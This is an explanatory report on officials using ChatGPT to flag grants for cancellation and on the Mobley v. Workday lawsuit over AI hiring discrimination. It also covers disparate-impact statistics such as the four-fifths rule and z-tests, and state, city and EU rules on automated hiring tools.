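Most of the grants would probably have been cancelled even without ChatGPT. McDonald testified that the aim, as he understood it, was "a clean slate" as far as possible. DOGE marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, so roughly 400 others lost their funding without that label. If about 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists and about 40 survived, officials cancelled some 97 percent of the total, so a "No" from ChatGPT offered very little protection. Even the reading program in West Texas may have lost its grant.

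ChatGPT may still have made the cancellations easier. Wolfson testified that he first thought the review was about DEI, and that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear it covered anything that didn't fit the administration's priorities. A long list of "Yes" answers could have helped justify that expansion.

ChatGPT also saved time. A person spending five minutes on each description would have needed about 97 hours to write 1,162 explanations. DOGE was in a hurry, and Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had pushed McDonald to move faster because the work had been "dragging out for two or three weeks". A keyword search is just as fast, but ChatGPT also produced a one-sentence justification for each grant, which made it look as though someone had considered every project individually.

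The number of grants cancelled only because of ChatGPT can't be determined, because the 1,057 grants include those the staff had flagged, and McMahon doesn't count the two groups separately. Some messages are also gone because the officials used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon declined to penalize the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages.

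The absurd classifications resulted mainly from the question's wording. Anyone could test this by resubmitting the published descriptions with a definition of DEI and without the words "at all", then checking whether the Boston Pops tapes and the whaling museum get a "No".

There is much less evidence that ChatGPT itself was biased against any group. In the hiring audits, researchers asked a neutral question about whom to interview, so a gap between Black and White names had to come from the model. Fox instead asked about diversity, and "Yes" is a defensible answer for a project about Chinese American veterans. The two veterans' projects also differed in too many ways to show bias by comparing them. A proper test would change only "Chinese American" to "Irish American" and compare the answers.

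The discrimination came mainly from how the officials used ChatGPT's answers. They treated a connection to a minority group as a reason to cancel a grant, and Fox had been searching for such connections before he used ChatGPT. A more accurate model would have avoided the mistake about the whaling museum, but it would still have flagged the film about the Colfax Massacre.

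## Hiring software in court: Mobley v. Workday

An employer that buys screening software relies on choices the seller made, so the seller may share the blame if it discriminates. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday is the leading test of that idea. Thousands of employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone. Almost four years after Mobley sued, Judge Rita Lin has yet to decide which applicants may take their claims to trial together.

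### More than a hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, which dismissed his complaint in November 2022. He sued on February 21, 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Lin dismissed his first court complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. Law and the Workplace (2024) reported that he had relied too heavily on his own experience and had not made clear whose use of the tools he was challenging.

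Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarizes the amended complaint, which is much more specific. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, and that all of them rejected him. One job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

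Mobley's résumé lists his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and the year he graduated, 1995. Software could infer his race and approximate age from these details. Some employers also required a personality test, and he argues that people with depression are likely to do worse on such tests.

An email sent at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that a computer sent the rejection, but weak evidence of why the applicant was rejected. The employer might have set a simple rule, such as rejecting everyone who lacks a particular license.

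The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that average chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about one in 2,700. But some applicants have much worse odds than average, for reasons that may have nothing to do with race, age or disability. Among so many applicants, a good number must have had similar runs of rejections. Lin accepted Mobley's rejections as enough to let the suit continue, which requires much less than proof.

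### When a software company counts as an employer

The federal laws Mobley relies on forbid discrimination by employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024, Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring task to it, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to advance, whether a person or a program does the work.

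Lin explained the limit with the example of an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin reasoned that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

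According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC supported Mobley with a different argument, that Workday functions as an employment agency. Lin rejected that theory because such agencies find workers for employers, whereas Mobley had found the job postings himself.

Workday denies the claims. It told Fortune (2025) that its "AI recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep "full control and human oversight". It also said the tools assess only qualifications and are not trained to identify race, age or disability. In a description of HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024, Workday says it removes features that correlate with race or gender and replaces exact distances to the job with broad ranges.

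These precautions are sensible, but human control protects applicants less than it seems to. Wilson and colleagues found that people tend to copy biased recommendations, so a grade can keep someone from getting an interview even if a recruiter makes every decision.

### Suing together

The federal age discrimination law allows people with similar claims to sue in a collective, which each of them must choose to join. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), dated May 16, Lin provisionally approved one for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and "were denied employment recommendations". She set three conditions for that phrase:

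1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The software gave the employer that result or rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday replied that it makes no recommendations and that the collective therefore had no members. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a denied recommendation. She told the two sides to work out which other grades, if any, should also count.

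Workday also objected to the size of the collective, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and hundreds of millions of people might be able to join. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Workday then tried to keep HiredScore out of the case, calling it a "separate product", as People Matters reported, but Lin included it.

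Lin wrote that when applicants seek an order to stop a practice, their injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so they did not have to show that they would have got the job. Damages are different because an unqualified applicant may have lost nothing that a court can compensate. People had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview, and more than 15,000 did.

### Data that neither company will hand over

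The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence than getting past Workday's early objections. In January 2026, two days before their request for a class action was due, Lin wrote that their lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), she noted that Workday had given them a list of customers the previous October, but they had not yet demanded records from any of those customers. She set aside the deadline and suggested that they bring in more lawyers.

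On May 29 the plaintiffs lost two disputes over evidence, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles such disputes, let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers, however, had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

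Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports it had prepared for the government about its own workforce. They matter because Workday uses the same AI tools when it hires.

The ruling on bias tests protects a company's ability to get frank legal advice, but it also lets the company best placed to detect discrimination keep its findings secret. Workday still tells the public that it tests its products rigorously. On its website, Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* presents an analysis by an outside firm, Secretariat, of how demographic groups fared when Workday itself used the tool. Results from one software company's hiring are a poor guide to how the tool works for a hospital or a supermarket chain.

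### California law and the risk of an appeal

On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that only employees, not job applicants, can sue over a policy's disparate impact on older people. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the result unsurprising. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have sided with employers on this question, so a later appeal could still end the age claims. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

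On June 22 she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her reasoning. The law can apply even if the applicant and the job are in another state, because Workday has its headquarters in California and allegedly designs and runs the tools there. Workday would also be liable for its own conduct under that law, so the plaintiffs would not first have to prove that each of its customers discriminated.

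The same ruling allowed plaintiff Jill Hughes's disability claim to proceed. Her claim rests on the theory that software can reject applicants over signs of illness, such as a gap in employment for medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so she did not decide whether it had merit.

### Workday's case against a group trial

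On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve a class action over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workers, which could lead it to favor applicants who resemble those workers. Workday disputes this.

Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to Workday.

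It also argues that the case involves many different systems. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight (which grades how well an application fits a job), and Fetch (which finds past applicants for new openings). Two companies built them using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is a serious weakness for an age discrimination case. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, but using them requires the applications.

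Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that many of their rejections had nothing to do with the AI, but the point is weaker than it sounds because most applicants everywhere get rejected. A more useful comparison would be the gap between age groups at each set of employers. Suppose employers without the features interview 12 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of older ones. If employers with the features have the same 2-point gap, the software probably adds nothing, but a 5-point gap would be a good reason to suspect it.

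Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, most members of the collective will probably give up, because few people can afford to sue a large company over a job they might not have got anyway.

### Is the software generative AI?

Most of the applications in the case probably never went through a large language model. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application and uses machine learning to calculate how similar they are, according to Workday's *Concept* (2023), a guide for administrators. This method is closer to the embedding models that University of Washington researchers tested than to a chatbot.

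Workday's release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026) describes a new version of Spotlight in which a large language model compares the résumé with each required qualification and determines the final grade. The new version also gives recruiters a plain-language explanation for each match. The claims in *Mobley* go back to 2020, so this version can account for only a small part of the period they cover.

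The case is therefore weak evidence about generative AI, although its outcome will affect companies that sell the technology. Lin's test for an agent depends on the task an employer hands over, so it would also apply to a language model. Checking qualifications one by one may reduce bias because it relies less on a general impression. The explanations are less reassuring, since a model's stated reasons can conceal a bias, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's audit.

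### How to prove a disparate impact

The plaintiffs must identify a specific hiring practice and show that it causes a significant negative effect on a protected group.

Even then, the defendant can win a race or sex case by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, though the plaintiffs can respond with a less discriminatory alternative that works as well. In an age case, the defendant only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An employer could easily defend requiring a nursing license for a nursing job, but a tool that marks people down for a 1995 graduation date would be harder to defend.

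Causation is difficult to establish when the data come from many employers. Suppose one employer advances 60 percent of applicants and another advances 20 percent, both without regard to age. Of 1,000 younger applicants, 800 apply to the first employer and 200 to the second, so 520 advance. Of 1,000 older applicants, 200 apply to the first and 800 to the second, so 280 advance. The combined figures look like severe discrimination, although neither employer discriminated.

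Statisticians avoid this mistake by comparing people who applied for the same job and then combining the results. They need detailed applicant data for this, which is why Beeler's ruling hurt the plaintiffs. A paired audit would separate cause from coincidence more directly. An expert could rerun stored applications through the software with only the graduation year changed, but someone would have to provide the applications and the software.

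### What the four-fifths rule compares

The four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies' guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age, so the rule is not an official test for the age collective's claims against Workday.

Suppose software advances 56 percent of White applicants and 53.9 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 53.9 / 56, or 0.96, which easily clears the threshold of 0.80. Whether chance could explain the gap is a separate question. Statisticians divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the random differences they would expect between two such groups:

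z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. Chance alone would produce a z above 1.96 less than one time in 40, and a gap that large in either direction less than one time in 20. The table uses the same two rates for groups of different sizes.

| Applicants in each group | Fewer Black applicants advanced | z | Chance of a gap this large in either direction |
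|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.94 | About 1 in 3 |
| 10,000 | 210 | 2.98 | About 1 in 350 |
| 100,000 | 2,100 | 9.44 | Practically none |

The ratio is 0.96 in every row. The gap becomes statistically significant once each group has more than about 4,300 applicants. A system as large as Workday's could pass the four-fifths rule even if the gap kept thousands of people from getting an interview. But a statistically significant gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications.

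The rule can also raise a false alarm. If a small firm advances three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision would have made the two groups' selection rates equal.

### When software reacts to a name

If a model advances Emily but rejects Lakisha when their résumés differ only in name, disparate treatment describes its bias better than disparate impact does, because the model is not applying a neutral rule.

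Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Under the precedent she followed, a company's knowledge of a harmful effect isn't enough to show intent. She allowed Mobley to ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges.

A good counterargument is that disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against a battery maker that barred fertile women from certain jobs, although the company said it wanted to protect their future children. The explicit sex-based rule was disparate treatment whatever the motive. McMahon similarly didn't need to find hostility in the grants case. But the defendants in both cases had chosen to classify people, unlike a developer whose model learns during training to respond differently to different names. A court might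 find intent more readily if the developer discovered this through a paired audit and kept selling the model unchanged.

The label matters because a defendant can't excuse disparate treatment by race as a business necessity, and victims can claim kinds of damages that are unavailable for disparate impact. Nothing made public so far shows that Workday's tools react to names. Mobley's theory is about indirect signs such as his college, Morehouse, but the language models in Karvonen and Marks's audit favored Morehouse graduates.

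### Rules in force and rules on hold

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement the lowest priority. The EEOC, which had backed Mobley a year earlier, has also removed its guidance on AI in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The order doesn't repeal any statute, so private suits like Mobley's can continue. But applicants must now find their own lawyers and evidence, which can take a long time, as it did in Mobley's case.

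New York City has the best-known audit law. Employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The audits compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not test Mobley's age or disability claims. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' results, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool falls outside the law's definition.

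Enforcement has been poor. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

Several states have chosen to extend ordinary discrimination law instead:

- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated decision systems since October 1, 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court may consider whether an employer did any.
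- **Illinois** has banned AI with a discriminatory effect in employment since January 1, 2026, along with the use of zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers must tell people when they use AI, but they don't have to audit it.
- **Connecticut** has barred employers since October 1, 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024 that would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations and a chance to ask for human review. These would help applicants who otherwise wouldn't learn that software had rejected them, but an explanation of one rejection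 can't show whether rejection rates differ between groups.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Unlike a lawsuit, they would apply before anyone has been harmed, though their weakest part is the reliance on human oversight.
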